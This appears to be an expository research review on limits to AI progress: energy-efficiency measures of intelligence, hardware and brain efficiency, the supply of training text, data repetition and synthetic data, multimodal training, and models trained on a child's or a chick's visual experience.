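accuracy per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power

accuracy per joule = average accuracy ÷ average energy per query

From 2023 to 2025, accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold and accuracy per joule rose 18-fold. Better models improved both measures by a factor of 3.1. Better hardware improved accuracy per watt by a factor of 1.7 and accuracy per joule by a factor of 5.9, because new processors mainly produce answers faster, and accuracy per watt ignores time. If a processor used half the power but took ten times as long, its accuracy per watt would double even though each answer used five times the energy.

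Both ratios treat accuracy as a quantity of intelligence, so a program that guesses at random on questions with ten options would beat every real model, because it gets 10 per cent right with almost no power. Accuracy also can't rise above 100 per cent. The share of queries on which small models did at least as well as the largest ones rose from 23.2 to 71.3 per cent, so it can grow by at most another factor of 1.4. The ratios are more useful for comparing systems with about the same accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also counted only the power of the AI processor and usually ran one query at a time, which leaves out the gains from processing queries in batches.

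Takahashi and Hayashi avoid test scores and measure bits per joule, with separate ratios for learning and control. Learning efficiency is

η = I(W_after; Z | W_before) / E

Here W is the system's internal state, Z is the feature of the environment it has to learn, and E is the energy it uses. The numerator is the number of bits the system has gained about Z. A robot that uses 100 joules to find out which of 1,024 equally likely floor plans it is in gains 10 bits, so its efficiency is 0.1 bits per joule. The Landauer limit caps this efficiency at 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule for a machine that reuses its memory. Control efficiency is the number of bits of influence over future observations divided by the energy used. A thermostat that can reliably bring a room to any of four temperatures has 2 bits of influence.

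These measures assume that intelligence involves learning about the world and acting on it, but they don't require the system to do anything worthwhile with either ability. The learning measure requires defining Z, the hidden variables behind the data. A designer of floor plans can do this, but nobody can list the hidden variables behind all the text on the internet, so Takahashi and Hayashi suggest measuring how well a model compresses its data instead. They present the ratios as a way to compare systems on a fixed benchmark, not as a universal score.

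Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that none of these measures explicitly counts *useful* knowledge. In one example, two learners use the same energy to store one bit each, but only the first learner's bit helps it choose the right action. The objection is fair for raw counts of stored information but weaker against Takahashi and Hayashi's measure, because a benchmark designer can define Z as the useful bit alone. Either way, a person has to decide what is useful before measuring.

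### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that chips could become about 100 times more efficient within the current technology and about a million times more efficient if they approached the Landauer limit. It estimates that today's chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule and puts the Landauer ceiling at 3 × 10^19, assuming 8-bit numbers and about 10 erased bits per operation. Reversible computing could exceed that ceiling.

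The first figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who measured the room for improvement relative to the H100. A chip that reaches 10^13 FLOP per joule at the same precision would already be seven times as efficient as the H100, leaving room for a further improvement of about 30 times. If it reached that efficiency by using less precise numbers, more than a factor of 30 would remain.

Forethought estimates that software has much more room to improve, about 12 orders of magnitude in effective compute. It assumes that a future model will need 10^29 FLOP of training, five orders of magnitude more than the 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's add another 4 to 10. This estimate is much less certain than the one for chips. Carlsmith's range alone means that the human figure could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and no physical law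 sets a bound for software as Landauer's limit does for hardware.

### Is the brain near the physical optimum?

Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency physics allows for a computer of its size. If so, hardware that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room for improvement, and a human-level AI system could not quickly become far more capable by redesigning its chips.

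Cannell estimates how much power the brain's synapses and wiring need. A synapse that multiplies signals with 8-bit precision needs about 2^16 charged particles, which he rounds up to 100,000, to average out thermal noise. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, each multiplication takes about 10^−15 joules. The brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 of these operations per second, so its synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain also has about a million kilometres of fibres, each carrying perhaps 10 bits per second. Moving a bit one nanometre takes 10^−19 joules, so the wiring needs another watt. The total is within about a factor of ten of the 10 watts he attributes to the brain.

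The first part depends heavily on precision, because each extra bit quadruples the number of particles. At 5 bits, which Cannell cites as a measured average for some synapses, the minimum is 64 times lower. He replies that the most precise synapses account for most of the total, so a lower average would reduce it by much less than that.

The second part drew the stronger criticism. Cannell models a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which must use roughly a bit's worth of energy to pass a signal on. The physicist Steven Byrnes objects that a wire doesn't copy bits from segment to segment. On a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole length almost at once. The energy lost rises with the square of that voltage, and chips use about 500 millivolts because transistors need that much to switch reliably. The wires could carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts,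 which would use roughly 500,000 times less energy. Getting there is a problem of engineering rather than physics, because it would take tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch, and Byrnes doubts that either will reach commercial chips soon.

Another critic calculated that a thick coaxial cable would lose about 200 times less energy per bit per millimetre than Cannell's figure. Cannell answered that he had meant ordinary wiring in dense circuits, not every possible cable, and regretted having called the limit fundamental. The organizer of a prize contest on the question had been sympathetic to Cannell and claims no expertise. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organizer concluded that the segment model is "likely invalid" but that many of Cannell's points about brain and computer design are sensible.

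These objections do not refute Cannell's weaker claim that the brain is efficient for a machine made of slow cells and leaky fibres. But even if every operation in the brain used the least possible energy, the brain could perform far more operations than a task requires. A better algorithm would then save energy by reducing the number of operations.

A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because an AI server with human-level performance could use 1,000 times the brain's power and still be affordable to run. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

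## Does training need more than text?

More efficient chips improve a model only if it has enough to learn from. Pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by about 3 per cent, according to figures used in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025). Developers could therefore run out of text. Text could also limit AI by leaving out things that a capable system has to learn, in which case more of the same kind would not help.

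### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues predicted that language models would use up high-quality text by 2024. They counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, assuming a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that training on carefully filtered web pages can work better than training on curated text, and that models can train on the same text several times with little harm. In a 2024 update, Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

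The new estimate starts from Google's index, which holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes about 4 bytes, so the index contains roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published median is 510 trillion because the estimate allows for uncertainty in each of these numbers. Villalobos and colleagues then assume that 10 to 40 per cent of the text is good enough to train on, and that training on it repeatedly is equivalent to having up to five times as much. These two adjustments nearly cancel. Private messages and other unindexed text would add much more, but developers are unlikely to use them on a large scale because of legal obstacles.

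Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training sets of 2024 contained about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the stock. Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate they would match the stock in 3.4 years. At the 3.7-fold annual growth in a separate Epoch AI estimate, they would match it in 2.3 years. The 2024 update gives an 80 per cent chance that models will start using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

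The date when the text runs out depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and training data. Many now train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. If they use five times as much, the stock lasts until 2027, and at 100 times it would have run out in 2025. Companies rarely publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how close the largest ones are to using the whole stock.

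Running out of text would slow progress but not stop it at first. A developer could keep training on the same 300 trillion tokens and make the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues think this could improve performance as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text. Performance would then level off, because under the scaling law a larger model doesn't reduce the error that comes from limited data. That error was 0.16 for Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With 300 trillion tokens it would fall to about 0.04, if the law still holds at that scale, and adding parameters would not reduce it further.

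### Rereading the same text

One pass through a body of training text is called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, to measure how much additional passes help. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs. Its error was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of an identical model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens of unrepeated text.

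They summarized the value of rereading as

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The fitted constant R* is about 15. For each unique token, the formula gives:

| Passes | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
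| Unlimited | 16 |

By this formula, a developer with enough compute can make a text worth up to 16 times its length. But the formula doesn't account for the harm that extra passes eventually do in practice. A network trained on the same examples too many times starts to memorize them, and its predictions for new text get worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen but, as Kim and colleagues point out, left most of the affected runs out of the fit.

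Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training runs that repeated their text with runs that used the same text once and runs that used an equal amount of entirely fresh text. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a single-pass comparison did worse than the single pass. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as fresh text, but after that the value fell faster than the older formula predicts. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth on average half as much as fresh ones after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. The older formula predicts 25 passes for every model.

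The damage from repetition depends on how much unique text there is for each parameter. Chai and Xiong measured the extra error, compared with fresh text, as

ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) × N / U

R is the number of passes, including the first, and N is the number of parameters. The error is in bits per byte of text. If a model with 300 million parameters reads 6 billion tokens four times, z is 0.15 and the extra error is 0.003. With only 600 million tokens, z is 1.5 and the extra error is about 0.03, nearly 12 times as much.

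With the amount of unique text fixed, the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. This difference helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition. If a company keeps enlarging its models after the supply of text has stopped growing, it can expect less benefit from repeating text than small experiments suggest.

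### Training with unlimited compute

Better training methods can delay the damage from repeating data. Kim and colleagues looked for the lowest error they could reach with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With standard methods, more passes over the text lowered the error at first and then raised it, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

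Kim and colleagues got much better results with stronger weight decay, which discourages memorization by shrinking every parameter slightly at each training step. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also found that strong weight decay removed about 70 per cent of the harm from overfitting. Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Each model seems to learn somewhat different patterns from the text.

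| Method | Lowest error, estimated | Text the standard method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 458 million |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited size and number of models | 3.17 | 1.03 billion |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite compute. The best measured result came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, which did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times the text. If each model made 16 passes over the text, as the paper's rule of thumb implies, the five together took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 11,000 times the compute of a Chinchilla-style run on 200 million tokens. Compute can therefore replace text, but it is an expensive substitute for a developer who has to buy it.

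A model doesn't need all of that compute every time it answers. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models, each with 300 million parameters, generate text, then trained a single model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original text. The single model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage. Even a model trained partly on the output of just one model of the same size did better than the model that produced the output.

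They also reported a larger gain in mathematics. An ensemble further trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text scored 40.6 per cent on average over three tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but part of it came from better settings. Adjusting the parameters after smaller batches of examples raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 before any rereading or ensembling. The model trained on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings, so better ones might have raised its score too.

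Their data scaling law predicts that the fivefold gain will persist with more text. But they tested at most 1.6 billion tokens, almost 200,000 times less than the estimated stock, so the prediction extends far beyond their data. Some other methods give smaller gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added training in which models predicted the next token with random parts of the earlier text hidden. They found that this had the same effect as using about 1.3 times as much unique text.

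### Text written by machines

A developer can have another model rewrite a document instead of repeating it word for word. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained models on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla ratio recommends. Whenever a model stopped improving, they trained a second model to rewrite the same documents in ways that would help the first. They rewarded the second model for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that the first model had not yet learned. For example, it might turn a sentence about where a forecasting method came from into a question and an answer. Measured by how much unique text would give the same improvement, rewriting was 3.4 to 5.2 times as effective as plain repetition. For the two larger models, it also did better than training on the same amount of text without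 any repetition.

The second model had already learned from far more text than the documents it rewrote. Some of that knowledge may have leaked into the rewritten text, although the reward for faithfulness was meant to prevent this. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) has the same difficulty, but argues that its gains don't come only from the rewriting model's knowledge. It found that simple rephrasing reduced the real text needed to reach a given error by a factor of 1.48.

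Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models to compare several kinds of machine-written text. With large amounts of training text, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text by itself was no faster than web text. The gain from mixing would probably be smaller for a company that already filters its text carefully, because the web text in the study was unfiltered and rephrasing cleans text up.

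A model trained only on textbooks that another model invented from a few keywords had notably higher error in many subjects. Models trained on mixtures that included such textbooks showed signs of model collapse, in which models that learn from other models' output lose the rarer kinds of text. Kang and colleagues saw no such signs with rephrased text.

Compute can also produce text that contains new information when something other than a model checks the result. A program that plays Go against itself learns from the rules which moves led to a win. A model that writes computer code can run it and keep only the versions that pass the tests. Epoch AI speculates that generating good synthetic text would only about double the compute needed for training. Suppose the model that writes the text was trained with a tenth of the new model's compute, and so is about 3.2 times smaller. Generating a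 token normally takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. If the smaller model uses ten times that to reason before it writes, it needs 2 × 10 ÷ 3.2, or about 6, FLOP per token for each parameter of the new model. Training the new model takes about the same amount, so the total roughly doubles.

Mathematics and programming suit this method because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Many facts about the physical world can't be checked inside a computer. Rewriting a description of a bicycle ride, for example, won't add any information about balance that the original left out.

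### The case that text is too narrow

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that text contains too little information, and too little of the right kind, for a machine to learn how the world works. He compares a language model's training text with what a child sees in its first four years. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an early version of the calculation. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and each carries perhaps 10 bytes per second:

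16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

LeCun compared the text used to train a large language model, about 10^13 bytes, with the data a child had seen, about 10^15 bytes. He concluded that the child had seen 50 times as much data, although these figures give a ratio closer to 100.

In a more recent version of LeCun's comparison, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the text on the internet and the child's visual input both come to about 10^14 bytes, so the child no longer has the lead. The estimate for text is ten times as large as before, and the estimate for vision is a tenth as large, which implies one byte per second from each nerve fibre. LeCun still concludes that a small child takes in as much data through sight alone as the largest models do in training.

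Counting tokens instead of signals in the optic nerve changes the comparison again. Video is very repetitive, because neighbouring points tend to have similar colours and most of a scene stays the same from one moment to the next. Epoch AI assumes that an efficient program can describe one second of video in about 22 tokens. At that rate, four years of vision contain 1.3 billion tokens, less than one ten-thousandth of the number in the largest text collections of 2024.

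In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, 2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister arrive at a far lower rate still. They estimate that a person's behaviour expresses about 10 bits of information per second across a wide range of activities. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about 1 bit because English is so predictable. Zheng and Meister contrast the 10 bits with the roughly one billion bits per second that enter through the senses.

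| What is counted | Bits per second | Total over 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, LeCun's earlier rate | 160 million | 1.2 × 10^15 bytes |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's later rate | 16 million | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes |
| Optic nerves, a low estimate | 1 million | 7 × 10^12 bytes |
| Video as 22 tokens per second | 700 | 5 × 10^9 bytes |
| Choices expressed in behaviour | 10 | 7 × 10^7 bytes |

Estimates of how much data a four-year-old has received range from 72 megabytes to more than a million gigabytes. Text collections of 10,000 to 100,000 gigabytes fall inside that range, so whether the child or the model has had more data depends on which estimate is used.

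None of the rows measures what a child learns. The rate for behaviour is too low, because a person can learn from things that never affect a deliberate choice. Someone watching a street makes few decisions, but their visual system may still be adjusting to how objects move and hide one another. The rates for the optic nerve are too high, because the brain could already have predicted most of the signal. Chollet counts as experience only information that is relevant and new to the learner.

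LeCun replies to the point about repetition that a system needs redundancy to learn without labels. Such a system learns by predicting a missing part of its input from the rest, which works only if the parts are related. Film of random noise takes more bytes to store than film of a falling ball, but it contains nothing to predict. This is a good reason not to dismiss video for compressing well. It also weakens LeCun's own argument from the number of bytes, because the noise would score higher than the ball by that measure.

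A better version of the argument is that text leaves things out. People rarely write down that a cup stays where they put it or how hard they grip an egg, because their readers already know. A camera records many such things without anyone describing them. Researchers have tested how much a machine can learn this way by training models on video from cameras worn by children, but so far these models have had far less than four years of video.

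LeCun also thinks predicting video needs a different method from predicting text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but there are too many possible next video frames to list. A model that must predict a single frame tends to average the possibilities into a blur. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns the scene into a more abstract description and makes its prediction at that level, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves.

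### How far text goes

Models that learn from text alone can already do a great deal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which reads and writes only text, can solve problems in scientific programming. By METR's measurements, the best agents of 2026 complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. Most of those agents can also process images, so their success isn't purely a result of text, but the tasks consist largely of reading and writing code. One would expect text to be enough for such tasks, so success at them is weak evidence about whether a model could learn a physical task such as repairing a sink.

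People born blind offer a different kind of evidence, because they learn what things look like without seeing them. For *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed on everything except colour.

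Colour was also the easiest feature for sighted people to describe. If blind people had learned mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Instead, they seemed to work out an animal's appearance from other things they knew, such as what kind of animal it was and where it lived. Language had given them a structure from which they could infer facts nobody had told them, and a language model could in principle do the same.

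A later study by Kim, Bedny and others found that blind and sighted people disagreed about the usual colours of particular objects but had similar ideas about why objects have the colours they do. The two groups also had similar reasons for expecting colour to be more consistent in some kinds of things than in others.

This is strong evidence that people can learn much of what vision teaches through their other senses and language, but weaker evidence that text alone is enough. A blind person can pick up a toy elephant, hear a dog approach and walk around a table, and so already knows what shapes, distances and solid objects are, whereas text-only models have none of this experience.

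Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same internal description of the world. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and similar inputs get similar lists. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to networks trained on images, and the captions of those pictures to language models. For each picture, they found the other pictures with the closest representations. They did the same for the captions, then counted how often the two sets of neighbours matched.

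Language models that predicted text better also matched the vision networks better. Huh and colleagues argue that this happens because pictures and sentences come from the same world, so any system that gets good enough at predicting either should end up modelling that world. If they are right, a model trained on enough text would learn much of what it could have learned from images.

However, the overlap was small. The best score was about 0.16, where 1 means that all the neighbours match, and Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the rest is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the score, as one would expect if two representations can match only on what both inputs contain. A language model's representation won't include the shape of a particular leaf if no caption describes it.

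Rishi Jha and colleagues reported a stronger result in 2025 in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They learned to translate the representations of one text model into those of another without any matched examples, which would be very hard if the two shared little structure. But they mainly compared models that had all learned from text, so the result supports convergence within one modality more than convergence between text and vision.

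### Training on several kinds of data together

If text runs short, images and video would add a lot of material. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that comes to roughly 440 trillion tokens, about as much as the text on indexed web pages. Publicly available audio would add another 50 to 100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues give larger figures, 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video, partly because they count about 30 tokens per image or second. After adjusting for quality and repeated use, Epoch AI estimates that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens of data of all kinds will be available by 2030.

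These totals count video tokens and text tokens as equally useful. Their relative usefulness depends on the task and on whether learning from one kind of data helps with the other.

Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, published in 2023. They ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, code, images and speech, and models of up to 30 billion parameters. For a model trained on an equal mixture of two kinds of data, they wrote the error as

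L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L₁ and L₂ are the errors the model would have if it trained on each kind separately. C is the most that the two kinds can help each other. The last two terms are the harm they do by competing, for space in a model with N parameters and for influence in a training set of D tokens. (A, B, α and β are fitted anew for each pair of modalities, and differ from the constants in the Chinchilla law.)

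Competition shrinks as the model and its training set grow, while C, the reduction in error from joint training before competition is counted, stays the same. For example, if C is 0.10 and competition adds 0.15 in a small model, joint training raises the average error by 0.05. In a larger model where competition adds only 0.04, joint training lowers the average error by 0.06. Two modalities that seem to conflict in small experiments can therefore still be worth combining at scale.

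Aghajanyan and colleagues used the formula to predict how large a model had to be before speech and text would help each other. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on both, and it did significantly better than models trained on speech or text alone. Speech is a favourable case because it is largely the same language in another form. Epoch AI thinks there is too little research on transfer between modalities to conclude that images or video would help with text in the same way.

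In Google's PaLM-E, a language model that Danny Driess and colleagues trained further on images and robot data in 2023, competition between modalities also faded with size. The smallest version, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87 per cent of its performance at generating language. The largest, with 562 billion, lost about 4 per cent. The added training therefore did little harm to the largest model's language, but did not improve it.

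Researchers have found such an improvement mostly where text is scarce. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas trained language models with and without images, on amounts of text from very small to fairly large. Images helped the models learn word meanings when there was little text. The advantage almost vanished with more text, which suggests that images and text act as substitutes for this task.

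The kind of text can matter more. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of a model's ordinary text with computer code and tested the model only on tasks in ordinary language. Adding code helped as much as doubling the text. Code is abundant and has a strict logical structure, and a language model needs no new components to read it. A developer who is short of English prose might well try code before video.

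For tasks that involve seeing and moving, the order is reversed. In 2025, Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2, an example of LeCun's approach, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then gave it less than 62 hours of video from robot arms so that it could learn how an arm's movements change a scene. Given a picture of the goal, the resulting model could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, without practice there and without rewards.

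A million hours of video is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the child can do much more with its hands than pick things up and put them down. So video seems to teach a machine something about physical movement that it can use after very little experience with a robot, but the machine learns far less efficiently than a child. Some of the difference may come from the child's ability to act on what it sees, which a machine can't do when it learns from other people's videos.

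## What do machines learn from the experience of a child or a newborn animal?

The comparison of V-JEPA 2 with a four-year-old can't explain why the child learns more efficiently, because the two differed both in what they saw and in how they learned from it. Researchers can reduce the difference in what they saw by recording what a young human or animal sees and hears, then training a network on the recording. If the network still learns less, the cause should be either how it learns or something missing from the recording.

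Success in such an experiment is easier to interpret than failure. If a network that starts with random parameters learns what "ball" means from recordings of a child's experience, the recordings contain enough information to learn it without inborn knowledge of words. This holds even if children learn the word differently. If the network fails, it may lack a good learning rule, enough computation, something the child was born with, or a sense such as touch.

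### Learning words from one child

The SAYCam collection consists of video from three children who wore head cameras for one or two hours a week, from about six months of age to two and a half years. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used only the pictures. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added speech. It used 61 hours of video from one child between 6 and 25 months old, which gave 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

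Their model contains two networks, one that turns a video frame into a list of numbers and one that does the same for an utterance. Training brings the two lists closer together if the frame and the utterance occurred at the same time, and pushes them apart if they didn't. If adults say "ball" more often when a ball is in view, the numbers for "ball" end up close to the numbers for frames that show balls. The training data has no labels for which object an utterance refers to, or whether it refers to one at all.

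Vong and colleagues tested the model much as psychologists test toddlers, by giving it one word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The model's answer was the picture whose numbers were closest to those of the word.

| Model | Frames from the child's video (22 words) | Objects on a white background (64 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
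| Same recordings, with utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same recordings, with an untrained image network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on labelled pictures | 81.6% | 90.7% |

Pairing the utterances with the wrong frames reduced the score almost to chance, so the model had learned from words and objects occurring together. On the child's own frames, it came within about 5 points of CLIP, which was trained on over 10,000 times as many image-text pairs. But the model, unlike CLIP, had trained on footage from the same home. On clean pictures of new objects, CLIP was almost perfect, while the child-trained model was only modestly above chance. If the child-trained model guessed at random whenever it could not identify the answer, its score of 61.6 per cent on the child's frames means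 that it identified about 49 per cent of the answers without guessing. Its score of 34.7 per cent on the new objects corresponds to 13 per cent.

Brenden Lake, the senior researcher on the project, told Scientific American that today's models can make meaningful generalizations from less input than they get. The result with new objects supports this only weakly, because the model had mostly learned to name things as they looked in one child's surroundings.

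The classifier in the last row used the image network that Vong and colleagues had trained on the recordings, but learned the names from thousands of labelled frames. It scored 81.6 per cent on the child's frames, which suggests that the image network could already distinguish many things that the model couldn't name. Some of the model's errors came from learning names from ordinary speech, which is a poor source of labels. For example, adults talked about the child's hand mainly when the child was playing in sand, so the model confused "hand" with sand. Vong and colleagues estimate that one labelled frame was worth at least seven examples from natural speech.

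### Learning to see

Orhan and Lake (2024) asked in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* how much a network could learn from the pictures alone. Their best training method crops, recolours or blurs each frame to make altered copies, then trains the network to represent the copies the same way. The network has no built-in notion of objects, people or places.

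They then tested the network on nine tasks, such as naming objects, recognizing places and tracing the outlines of things. In most tasks they left the network unchanged and trained one extra layer on labelled examples. The table gives average scores as a percentage of what the same kind of network scored when trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs.

| Training material | Relative score |
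|---|---|
| One child, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| Three children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| No training | 18.6% |

The comparison somewhat favours ImageNet because two of the tasks use ImageNet pictures (altered in one case) and several others use similar photographs. One weakness of the child-trained networks was that they gave more weight to backgrounds and less to the objects in front of them. When Orhan and Lake trained another kind of network to complete half-hidden pictures, it could continue the colour and rough outline of a dog but not draw plausible legs.

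The recordings of all three children total about 40 days of waking life. Orhan and Lake estimate that a realistic childhood would require roughly 100 times more data. They have no doubt that this would improve performance, but leave open by how much.

The paper's own results give very different estimates of how much more data would help. Using recordings from three children instead of one provided 2.4 times as much video but raised the score by only half a point. If the score kept rising at that rate with each doubling, 100 times as much video would add less than 3 points. But ten times as many ImageNet photographs raised the score by 30 points. The photographs are far more varied than video from a few households, and a varied set of YouTube clips beat all the children's video with less than half the hours. New places and objects would therefore probably help more than extra hours in the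 same rooms. Neither rate is a reliable forecast, since the averages for the children's recordings have standard errors of 7 to 8 points.

A larger collection called BabyView could help to settle this. It contains more than 800 hours of video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), which trained two kinds of image-and-language model on it as baselines. That total is about 5 per cent of the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake. BabyView averages about 26 hours per child, so it adds variety but records much less of each child's life than SAYCam does.

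The BabyView camera has a taller field of view than earlier ones and better sound, which lets researchers transcribe speech automatically. But *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), which analysed 325 hours of recordings from 19 children, reports a word error rate of 35 per cent, so a model that learns from these transcripts gets much worse language input than the child did.

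### Chicks and transformers in the same world

A head camera misses some of what a child sees, but an experimenter can control everything a newborn chick sees from the day it hatches. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University uses this method, called controlled rearing, to compare chicks with vision transformers. These networks cut a picture into patches and have to learn from data how the patches relate. Older image networks are built to treat neighbouring points as related, so many researchers expected transformers to need more data than either those networks or brains.

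*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, 2023) compares transformers with chicks raised in a chamber containing a single object. The researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a simulated animal through it to record what it would see. They trained transformers on these images without labels, using time as the teaching signal, since images that occur close together probably show the same thing. Both the chicks and the transformers succeeded when tested on recognizing the object from different viewpoints.

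This is strong evidence against the claim that transformers always need more data than brains, because the transformers learned from visual experience as limited as the chicks' and the test was the same for both. The result also suggests that how much data a network needs depends on its training method as well as its architecture. A network that learns from unrelated photographs can't use the fact that an object stays the same as the viewer moves around it.

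However, the experiment doesn't show that chicks and transformers learn equally fast, because one of them might have succeeded with much less input. To find out which needs less, researchers would have to keep reducing the input until one of them failed. The task is also narrow, since a chick raised with one object doesn't have to tell hundreds of categories apart in cluttered rooms. And the images came from a simulated animal's movements, so the transformers didn't see exactly what any real chick had chosen to look at.

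### Language on a child's budget

Children acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. In *Call for Papers* (2023), Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues invited teams to narrow this gap by training models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The larger limit is higher than other estimates of how many words children hear. Vong and colleagues cite estimates of 2 to 7 million words a year, which would give a five-year-old 10 to 35 million. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, put the total at about 50 million.

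The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and individual people score a little under 90.

The winners of the first two years built on BERT, a network that learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. In the 2023 winner, each layer could draw on all the layers before it, and the model scored 80 per cent after training on 10 million words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word, and scored 81 per cent with 10 million words and 86 per cent with 100 million. GPT-2, which only predicts the next word, scored 75 per cent with 100 million.

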